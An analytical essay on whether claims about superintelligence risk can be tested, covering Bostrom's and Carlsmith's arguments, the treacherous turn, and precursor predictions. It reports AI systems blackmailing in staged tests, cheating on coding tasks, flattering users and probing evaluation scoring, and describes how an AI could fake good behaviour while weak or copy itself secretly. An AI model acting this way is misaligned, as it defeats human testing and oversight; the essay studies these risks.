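Thorstad offers a small piece of evidence against catastrophic pursuit. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. Imitation explains this refusal equally well, as it does the good behavior that Heylighen cites. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of safety if imitation makes the blackmail weak evidence of danger.

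Outside these staged tests, the evaluation organization METR reported in August 2026 that the AI agents involved in a security incident had mainly been trying to learn how an evaluation scored them. Information about scoring is useful for almost any goal that depends on the score, so the finding supports the pursuit claim. Imitation of people may have contributed, since students also try to find out what will be on an exam, but training that rewards high scores seems a likelier cause. It is also possible that the agents were pursuing a high score for its own sake.

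## Can claims about superintelligence be tested before it exists?

Nobody had built a superintelligence by December 2026, so claims about what one would do could not yet be tested directly. Weaker machines may still provide evidence for or against these claims, but how much depends on the exact claim and on whether those machines behave differently because they are weak.

### The claims about what would follow

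Bostrom makes the mildest of these claims in his preface, in the sentence that begins "If some day we build machine brains". He concludes only that a superintelligence could become very powerful. To refute this, a critic would have to show that no superintelligence could become very powerful.

One of Bostrom's bolder conditionals is that the first superintelligence might gain an unstoppable lead, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". But if several machines improved at about the same pace, none of them might get far enough ahead to take over.

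Bostrom also thinks people may get a single chance to make the machine safe. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of the book, summarizes his argument that a running AI will resist attempts to change its final goals, so people must give it the right ones beforehand. They would have only one chance if that resistance succeeded, but they would get a second if they could still switch the machine off. The Oxford Martin School (2014), in its announcement of the book, stresses the hopeful side of the argument, that people get to make the first move.

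Russell calls the comparison with gorillas "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible*, Tegmark makes the same point with tigers, and Ord uses a version of the argument in *The Precipice*. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith calls this kind of comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. One person without tools or education might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human power may owe as much to culture and technology as to intelligence. Most importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build machines.

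The last of these objections is the most serious. The gorillas' situation is evidence that a more capable species can end up with power over a less capable one. But it is a single case, and it shows very little about what a machine would do with such power if people had chosen how to train it.

### Bostrom's chain of premises

Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, breaks Bostrom's central argument into separate premises. In outline, it goes as follows:

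1. Someone may well create a superintelligence this century, because several technologies could lead to one and intelligent systems can help to improve themselves.
2. Even an early superintelligence would have the means to bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control.
3. A system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its final goals.
4. Whatever their final goals, all superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many physical resources as possible.
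5. A superintelligence is therefore likely to take control of everything on Earth and bring human civilization to an end.

Betz also argues that limiting what a superintelligence can do is unreliable, because it would probably find ways around the limits that people hadn't thought of, and that the only option left is to give it the right goals.

Evidence against the premises about power, goals and resources would matter most, because the argument fails if any one of them is false. Showing that one route to superintelligence won't work would matter less, because the others could still work.

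Betz's wording is also stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom's own summary, which Danaher quotes in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), is full of hedges.

| Link | Betz's version | Bostrom's version |
|---|---|---|
| Power | It has the means to control all resources. | It "may" be able to shape the future. |
| Goals | Abilities are largely independent of goals. | It "could easily" have goals unlike human ones. |
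| Resources | All such systems are likely to seek them. | It "would likely" have reasons to seek them. |
| Outcome | It is likely to end human civilization. | Humanity "could easily" become extinct quickly. |

A superintelligence that wanted few resources would be an exception to Betz's version but would be only weak evidence against Bostrom's. Bostrom's version also supports a weaker conclusion. If "may", "could easily" and "would likely" each meant a 50 percent chance, given that the earlier steps held, the chance of all three holding would be only 12.5 percent. To support a "default outcome", Bostrom needs either higher probabilities or another premise.

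### From a chain to a probability

Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the premises of an argument of this kind. The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and they may fall short of superintelligence. He estimated each probability below assuming that all the premises listed before it are true.

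| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
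| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

and it turns a series of conditionals into an unconditional forecast of about 5 percent by 2070. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He asks readers to hold all the figures lightly, and he says he hasn't defined the premises precisely enough for a prediction market.

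If new evidence changes the probability of one premise, the product changes in proportion. Raising Timelines from 65 to 100 percent raises the product from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. AI agents had solved famous open problems in mathematics by the end of 2026, so that premise is now close to true, if not already true. If Incentives also rises to 100 percent, the product reaches 9.9 percent. Faster progress in AI therefore can't take this forecast past 10 percent unless it also raises the probability of a later premise. To revise his forecast as he did, Carlsmith must have become more pessimistic about at least one of those later premises or made a larger allowance for disasters that don't fit his argument.

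The same evidence can make one premise more probable and another less. Suppose engineers catch a system secretly copying itself to another company's computers. This might raise Alignment difficulty from 40 to 60 percent, which alone would raise the product of the premises to 7.7 percent. But Carlsmith expects such warnings before any very large failure, and people may respond to them. If their precautions cut High-impact failures from 65 to 40 percent, the product falls to 4.7 percent, slightly below its original value.

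Refuting a premise would reduce the product of the premises' probabilities to zero, but some risk would remain. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports that the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, how likely the same premises were. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the early premises (80 percent for Timelines, 90 for Incentives and 58 for Alignment difficulty) but much less worried about the later ones (25 percent for High-impact failures, 5 for Disempowerment and 40 for Catastrophe).

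Those six figures multiply to about 0.2 percent, but the superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent, five times as high. Most of their disagreement with Carlsmith is about Disempowerment. If they had given it his 40 percent, their product would have been about 1.7 percent. Disempowerment is also one of the hardest premises to get evidence about before it is too late. The disagreement about Catastrophe is largely ethical, as Carlsmith points out, since it depends on how bad it would be for machines to take over from people. He moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on long-range questions is less proven.

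The gap between 0.2 and 1 percent illustrates a weakness of long chains. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. Ten premises at 90 percent each multiply to 35 percent. When judging a later premise, people may also fail to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His colleague Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praises the report as clear and well reasoned, but his own estimate was above 77 percent, partly because he thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

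*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead asks how people might survive. Science might hit a barrier, or governments might ban the most powerful systems. Failing that, the machines might have harmless goals, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one of these would be enough, so disaster requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the others before it have failed, the chance of disaster is about 6 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it is about 66 percent. Someone who puts the chance of disaster below 1 percent has to put the typical chance of failure below about 32 percent, which isn't absurd but needs a defense.

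### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that testing, the usual way engineers learn whether a machine is safe, may not work for a superintelligence. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, he imagines driverless cars and military drones that have fewer accidents as they get smarter. People conclude from years of data that "The smarter the AI, the safer it is". Researchers then develop a more general AI and test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. Its behavior improves as its intelligence increases, so they let it out, and it destroys them.

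Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would shut it down or change it if it didn't, and then pursues its real goals without warning once it is strong enough. According to *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, an agent below a certain level of capability may get more by trading with others than by fighting them, but above that level it can take what it wants by force. At some level it also becomes able to resist people who try to shut it down.

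In stranger versions of the turn, an AI might accept its own destruction if it expected its programmers to build a successor with similar goals, or deliberately malfunction in a way that made the engineers who examined it trust their next system more. The turn can also happen without any deception at the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money, but later it becomes clever enough to realize that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better. A lie detector would have found nothing wrong during the early tests, because the AI hadn't yet thought of the electrodes.

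The claim doesn't cover every machine that behaves well. In Bostrom's own story, the cars really are safer. To fake good behavior, a system has to care about what happens after the test, understand that people are testing it, and expect to gain by waiting. Carlsmith considers this a fairly specific pattern and isn't sure how common it will be, especially since people will be looking for it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which restates his premises as claims that evidence can bear on, lists one of these conditions, situational awareness, separately. A system has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A chess program doesn't, but a language model that remarks that a scenario looks like a test, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail experiments, has at least some.

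For systems that do meet the conditions, the value of a good test result depends on how often an unsafe system would slip. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system is unsafe. If safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to pass a test, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the estimate stays at 50 percent however many tests the system passes. But suppose a safe system always passes, and an unsafe one has a chance s of slipping in each test. After n clean tests,

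P(unsafe) = (1 − s)ⁿ / ((1 − s)ⁿ + 1)

The table gives the result for three values of s.

| Chance of a slip per test | After 20 clean tests | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 49.5% | 47.5% | 27% |
| 5% | 26% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

If unsafe systems slip even rarely, a long clean record is informative. But the formula assumes that each test is an independent chance to slip, and a system that has learned to recognize one test may recognize them all. Suppose that one unsafe system in five never slips. The initial 50 percent probability that a system is unsafe then consists of 40 percent for unsafe systems that sometimes slip and 10 percent for those that never do. Endless clean tests would rule out the first group but not the second, so the estimate would approach 10/(10 + 50), or about 17 percent. Testing could therefore cut the initial estimate by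 two thirds, but no further.

Danaher compares Bostrom's argument about the treacherous turn to the sceptical theists' defence of belief in God. Many philosophers take suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer dying alone in a forest fire, as evidence that there is no good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so people know too little to judge whether the suffering is pointless. Bostrom similarly denies that we can infer that an AI is safe because it seems safe. Danaher asks whether any amount of evidence would satisfy Bostrom and finds no clear answer in the book. He thinks this may reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity, or else give us a further reason to worry about AI.

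The comparison with God fits if behavior is the only evidence anyone can get, but engineers can test a machine in ways that nobody can test God. They can copy it, run it a thousand times with small changes, give it false opportunities to misbehave, and examine its internal workings. Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a few friendly conversations with a very capable system, but a much weaker reason to distrust every possible test.

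### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the broadest version of the complaint that claims about superintelligence can't be tested. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they note that critics expect its work to destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which argues that AI trained with anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

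The three critics ask for predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, and call a theory without any "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They note that millions of people use AI every day, and hardly anyone has caught it plotting to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it acted friendly. The critics reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

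The cookie example is weaker than it looks. If someone had spent months rewarding the coworker for handing out cookies and correcting every other impulse, the cookies would show much less about the coworker's character. A model's statement that it is friendly is weak evidence because the model has been trained in a similar way. Its conduct over millions of varied tasks, many of them unlike anything in its training, is better evidence, because an unsafe system would have had many more chances to behave unsafely.

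The critics also reject the idea of a single chance. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world. They say Microsoft is in that position now, since nobody could easily shut it down and it couldn't easily conquer anyone. During this stage, people could notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this argument with a story about people who try to enslave hostile dragons. In the story, slow growth wouldn't help, because the dragons would still burn their masters once they were fully grown. As the critics say, a story about imaginary animals can't show whether slower AI progress would help.

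Not all of this applies to the four older books. Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction almost certain, whereas Ord gives a figure of one in ten and Bostrom writes that it "could easily" happen. A more modest claim needs less evidence. Bostrom also thinks an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if we knew that its probability was only moderately small. The critics accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reinterpreting their theory after each new result. That accusation can't apply to the older books, because they predate ChatGPT, but it can apply to people who defend them today.

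The complaint about discounting good behavior applies to Bostrom, as Danaher had argued ten years earlier, and so does the complaint about the single chance. In one respect Bostrom's book is even harder to test than Yudkowsky and Soares's, which the critics attack. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about current training methods, so researchers can at least examine today's models for evidence. Bostrom's argument covers machines built by any method, so his defenders can always reply that a different design would behave differently. Russell's proposal is much easier to test, because researchers can build machines with fixed objectives and machines that are uncertain about human preferences, and compare them at any level of capability.

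### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems. Barnett and colleagues list six examples from the book's online appendix, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Yudkowsky and Soares write that such cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. If so, they have accepted a test, because the absence of such cases would have counted against the theory at least a little.

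The three critics respond that all six behaviors are human rather than alien, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. But almost anything a model learns from human writing will resemble something people do, so a theory of "human drives" also needs to rule something out before evidence can support it. The distinction may not matter much for safety. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues points out that a selfish human who became superintelligent could be disastrous.

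Flattery by AI systems is weak evidence for any of three views about superintelligence, because all three can explain it after the fact and nobody said beforehand what it would mean. Yudkowsky and Soares cite it as a sign of alien drives. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, cites it as evidence against them, because a machine that defers to people so eagerly isn't coldly pursuing power. It also fits Bostrom's example of a machine that wants to please its sponsor and is harmless at first.

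El Louadi goes through the argument from intelligence explosion to lethal goals and concludes that nobody has observed any of its steps in the sixty years since I. J. Good proposed the intelligence explosion. He says this absence should make people more sceptical. It should, but only slightly, because hardly any system before about 2020 was capable enough to take those steps, so most of the sixty years are weak evidence against the argument. Part of his record also soon went out of date. He wrote in November 2025 that human researchers had made every major breakthrough in AI design, and a year later AI systems were doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research.

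A claim that can't be tested early may still be true. Another commenter on the essay argues that some dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable systems, and that logical arguments count as evidence too. Someone who can work out how a model might fake good behavior in training has a reason for concern before any model can do it. This is right, but such an argument mostly shows that the behavior is possible. It can't justify anything like the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

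Sceptics have to meet the same demand. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented Carlsmith's estimate, objected that 5 percent means being 95 percent confident that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which seemed very high to the commenter. Cappelen and colleagues similarly want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive instead of only finding fault with stories of its destruction. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 doesn't show which side is right, because Bostrom's story also includes years in which smarter systems are safer. Sceptics still start with a slight advantage. Carlsmith himself acknowledges that detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and he counts this against his argument.

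Yudkowsky has answered the charge that his theory makes no early predictions by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between, which is true of many things. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of warm water will melt, though nobody can say which corner will melt first. But the same knowledge of heat also implies that the water will get colder as the ice melts, and we can check that with a thermometer. A theory that predicts the end with great confidence should normally imply something about earlier events. If it doesn't, those events can't support the theory, yet Yudkowsky and Soares's list of examples suggests that they think some do.

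### Predictions about weaker systems

Supporters of these conditional claims could expose them to refutation by using their theories about superintelligence to make predictions about weaker, existing systems. The table gives one such precursor prediction for each main claim.

| Claim about superintelligence | Prediction about weaker systems | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
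| The first one will probably gain a decisive advantage. | As AI does more of the work of improving AI, the leading developer pulls further ahead. | Rivals stay only a few months behind even when AI does most of the research. |
| People will get one chance to make it safe. | Safety methods that work on one generation of models often fail on a much more capable one. | The same methods keep working, unchanged, through several large jumps in capability. |
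| It may behave well only while it is weak. | Models that can tell a test from real use behave worse when they think nobody is checking, and the gap grows with capability. | Such models behave equally well in both cases, even when misbehaving would clearly help them. |
| If it is certain of its objective, it will resist correction (Russell). | Among equally capable systems, those with fixed objectives interfere with shutdown more often than those that are uncertain what people want. | The two kinds interfere equally often. |
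| Building one that won't seek power is much harder than building one that will but looks attractive to use (Carlsmith). | Developers keep releasing systems that pass their tests and later take access or resources that nobody gave them. | Such cases become rarer as systems become more capable and get more freedom to act. |

None of these results would refute the claim beside it, because a superintelligence might differ from everything before it, but some would be strong evidence against the claim. If the first superintelligence were going to leave everyone else far behind, it would be very surprising for rivals to stay close behind the leader for ten years while AI did most of the research.

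The most useful thing to know about the treacherous turn is how often testing would expose an unsafe system, and researchers can measure something close to that. They could train a hidden harmful goal into 50 of 100 models and ask a team that doesn't know which ones to find them. Suppose the team flags 45 of the 50 harmful models and 5 of the 50 harmless ones. A harmful model then has a 10 percent chance of passing and a harmless one has a 90 percent chance, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. A pass would lower the estimated probability that a model is harmful from 50 percent to 10 percent. If the team did no better than chance, the ratio would be 1, and a pass would leave the estimate at 50 percent.

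Goals that researchers plant may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident in training, and a more capable model may be better at hiding either kind. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the exercise with each new generation. If a team kept its success rate as the models improved, people would have good reason to trust its verdict on the next model.

For any of these predictions, supporters and sceptics need to state in advance how capable a system must be for a result to count. Otherwise supporters can dismiss every test in which a model behaves well by saying that the model was still too weak. Sceptics can dismiss bad behavior by saying that the researchers induced it or that the test was unrealistically simple, so they should also state in advance which experiment they would accept.

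## Which conditional claims can already be checked?

Some conditional claims in the books are about machines well short of superintelligence, so people can check them sooner. Bostrom made one about the game of Go, and its condition failed within two years of the book's publication. Another is about language, and its condition has arguably been met. Russell's list of missing breakthroughs and Bostrom's view of what happens after human-level AI both depend on a machine that didn't exist by December 2026, but a good deal of evidence already bears on them.

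### One dan a year

A dan is a grade of skill in Go. In a table of game-playing programs, Bostrom notes that by 2012 the Zen programs had reached 6 dan, the level of a very strong amateur, in fast games, and that Go programs had lately gained about one dan a year. He writes that if they kept improving at this rate, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade, which would be around 2022 counting from 2012, or 2024 counting from the book's publication.

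*Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* recounts that, as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game of Go. Six months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. A strict reading of "world champion" might put the date at May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. On either date, AlphaGo won at least five years early.

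*Book Review* counts this passage among Bostrom's predictions that were "spot on", presumably because a program did beat the champion within the decade. But the prediction was conditional on programs continuing to gain one dan a year, and they improved faster than that, so it was neither spot on nor a miss. If programs had improved at the old rate until the mid-2020s and people were still winning, that would have counted against the claim, though Bostrom could still have pointed to the word "might". A generous reader could take "this rate" to mean "at least this rate", which would make the condition true and the claim correct, but "about a decade" fits the exact rate better.

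The passage was still a poor guide to timing, because its only figure for when a machine would beat the champion was wrong. Suppose a reader in 2014 gave a 60 percent chance that the rate would hold, 25 percent that it would fall and 15 percent that it would jump. The chance of a win by 2017 was then about 15 percent, and it depended on a jump in the rate, which Bostrom's conditional did not cover.

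The old rate also depended on particular methods. Zen relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move largely by playing out many random games from it. AlphaGo combined tree search with deep neural networks trained on human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. Steady gains from one method are weak evidence about when somebody will find a better one. Bostrom had reason to be wary of his own extrapolation, since he says in the same chapter that a problem that looks hopelessly complicated sometimes has a surprisingly simple solution.

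### From chess to language

The same chapter describes a conditional, not Bostrom's own, that evidence has refuted. In the late 1950s several experts thought that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. The guess was reasonable, because great chess might well have required abstract concepts, flexible plans and some idea of what the opponent was thinking. But the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 was Deep Blue, which used a special-purpose algorithm and fast processors and could only play chess.

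Bostrom then reports a very similar conditional about language. He says many people thought that common sense and language understanding at a fully human level were "AI-complete", meaning about as hard to achieve as human-level AI itself. He takes this opinion to imply that an AI with an adult's grasp of language would in all likelihood be able to do everything else people can, or be "but a very short step" from it. When critics quote this claim alone, it seems more firmly his own than it is.

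The argument for this conditional was better than the argument for the one about chess. In the sentence "Anna couldn't get the sofa through the door because it was too wide," "it" is the sofa. If the last word were "narrow", "it" would be the door. Grammar doesn't settle what "it" refers to, so a reader has to know something about sofas and doors. Other sentences require knowledge of law, jealousy or cooking, and a machine that could interpret all of them correctly would need to know a great deal about the world.

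Whether language models have met the condition depends on what counts as understanding. The easiest standard to apply is performance with ordinary text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could summarize a contract, explain a joke and answer follow-up questions about either roughly as well as most adults, though it also made mistakes that hardly any adult would make. By this standard, 2023 is a reasonable date for when models met the condition, and choosing 2024 or 2025 instead wouldn't change the verdict much.

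A harder standard is being able to judge how good a difficult text is. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and that the models did worse than people. By this standard, the condition hadn't quite come true by November 2026. Other people use "understand" only for conscious experience of meaning. Nobody knows how to test a machine for that, so under this definition we can't tell whether the condition has come true.

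### Could the models do everything else?

Despite their success in mathematics, AI systems at the end of 2026 were still much weaker than people at some kinds of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can easily verify success and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

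METR got a similar result when it asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff considered none of the tests useful. Newsroom America gives a plausible reason for the gap. Developers have improved models largely by reinforcement learning, which works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

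The conclusion of Bostrom's conditional is about everything that human intelligence can do, which includes writing publishable research papers because some people can, even though most adults couldn't. The models of late 2026 therefore didn't satisfy the first half of that conclusion. This evidence may soon be out of date, since Kapoor and colleagues call these their first results and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

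That leaves the short step, for which Bostrom gave no length. The table takes the three standards for "understand" and tries two lengths.

| Meaning of "understand" | Has the condition come true? | If a short step is two years | If a short step is ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles ordinary text as well as an adult | Yes, around 2023 | The prediction failed | Open until about 2033 |
| Judges difficult arguments as well as people do | Not quite, by November 2026 | No test yet | No test yet |
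| Consciously grasps the meaning | Nobody can tell | No test | No test |

Even the failure in the first row is strong evidence against the claim but does not refute it, because Bostrom wrote "in all likelihood". Suppose that means 90 percent, and that the chance of general ability following within two years is 30 percent on a rival view, in which skill with language and other abilities are largely separate. The observed failure then has a probability of 10 percent on Bostrom's view and 70 percent on the rival view. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now give Bostrom's a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5 percent.

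"Step" may also refer to difficulty rather than time. In that sense, the step from the models of 2023 to models that match people at everything is short if it requires only more computing power and more of the same training, even if it takes ten years, and long if it requires several new ideas. Nobody will know which it is until a model matches people at everything.

A defender could easily make the conditional impossible to refute by saying that a model which can't do open-ended research doesn't truly understand language. General ability would then be part of what "understand" means, and the conditional would be true by definition. To avoid this, a defender has to choose a test of understanding without looking at what else the model can do.

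Still, the conditional about language has held up much better than the one about chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas systems that began as predictors of text now write software, prove theorems and work through legal documents. The people who called language AI-complete were right that learning it would bring many other abilities, though they seem to have overestimated how many would come at once.

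### Russell's missing breakthroughs

Russell avoided dates. The preface to *Human Compatible* says that nobody can predict exactly how the technology will develop, or on what timeline. He preferred to name the advances that had to come first. In an interview about the book, getAbstract Journal's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he says that human-level AI still requires breakthroughs that would produce four kinds of system:

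1. systems that understand human language in a real and not merely superficial way;
2. systems that direct their own thinking, so that they think about what is useful;
3. systems that learn concepts and theories cumulatively, using what they already know to learn more;
4. systems that reason and plan over long time scales.

Russell's claim is that the four abilities are necessary for human-level AI, so only a human-level AI that lacked one of them would refute it. A machine that had all four and still fell short of human level wouldn't refute the claim, because Russell doesn't say the abilities are sufficient.

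Such a machine is hard to imagine, because the list comes close to defining human-level ability. A machine that couldn't plan a week's work would fail at most professions. The riskier part of the claim is the word "breakthroughs", which implies that engineers need new ideas and can't reach human-level ability by giving existing methods more data and computing power. Evidence can support or undermine that part before anyone builds a human-level machine.

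Russell predicted the timing of progress on language well. In February 2020 he told the Carnegie Council (2020) that researchers had figured out vision in the previous decade and would figure out language in the new one, though not perfectly. But the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, dates from 2017, two years before his book. Much of the later improvement came from larger networks, more text and further training. This history counts against the need for a new breakthrough, unless one considers the newer training methods breakthroughs or denies that the models really understand language.

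Russell thinks long-range planning matters most. AlphaGo could think sixty or more moves ahead, he says, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor control decisions. People manage it by thinking at dozens of levels at once, from turning the wheel slightly to building a successful career. By 2026 machines had made real progress in long-range planning. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

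Without that direction, the results were more modest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of task that models can complete 80 percent of the time in OpenAI's and Google's own work. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Machines could therefore plan over hours and sometimes days, but not nearly as far ahead as benchmarks alone implied.

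Models have also partly learned to direct their own thinking. They now spend longer on harder problems, divide a job into parts and drop an approach that isn't working. But at OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar gap, in which a model that is good at working toward a given goal may be bad at deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

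Cumulative learning was probably the furthest behind. A model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a document and use it well for the rest of a job. When the job ends, it usually keeps only any notes it saved, and its developers have to retrain it to give it lasting knowledge. A new employee gets better at the work every month without being retrained.

Nobody can predict a date from this list, and Russell warns against trying. In the same interview he recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared on September 11, 1933, that extracting atomic energy was impossible, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

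### How soon after human level?

Bostrom compares progress in AI to a train that probably won't stop, or even slow down, at "Humanville Station". Experts in the surveys he reports gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 75 percent chance that it would arrive within thirty. A group of the field's most-cited researchers gave lower estimates of 5 and 50 percent. Bostrom says only that he gives a higher probability than the respondents did to superintelligence arriving "relatively soon" after HLMI.

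The period this claim covers starts when HLMI arrives, and AI's weakness at open-ended work suggests that HLMI hadn't arrived by December 2026. If it arrived in 2030, the experts' two figures could be scored in 2032 and 2060. Bostrom's own statement would be harder to score because he attaches no number to it.

His reasons are more specific than his estimate. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out the formula behind them:

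rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Once AI does the designing, smarter machines supply more optimization power, and the speed of progress depends on how recalcitrance changes.

Suppose that AI does all the research, that optimization power is proportional to the machine's intelligence, and that the first doubling of intelligence takes a year. The formula then gives these results:

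| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 6 months | 3 months | just under 2 years |
| stays the same | 1 year | 1 year | about 10 years |
| doubles | 2 years | 4 years | about 1,000 years |

All three cases look the same during the first year, so someone who saw only that year couldn't tell an explosion from a long, slow climb.

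Bostrom expects something like the top row. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need much stronger evidence than anyone has offered. Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because a machine trained on a small body of text could improve quickly by reading a whole library. Thorstad accepts that this would help, but not that it would help long enough to produce an explosion.

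Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, and computer chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies put in far more money and labor. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so handing them to machines won't remove it.

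He also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can become almost instantaneous and the rest can't get any faster, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Factories, power stations and mines take time to build, and chips face physical limits because their smallest parts are only about ten atoms wide. He also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

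Another of his arguments is weaker. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has led to only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. But those ratings are roughly logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in the odds. Whether intelligence has grown slowly or quickly depends on the scale, and people don't agree on a scale for intelligence.

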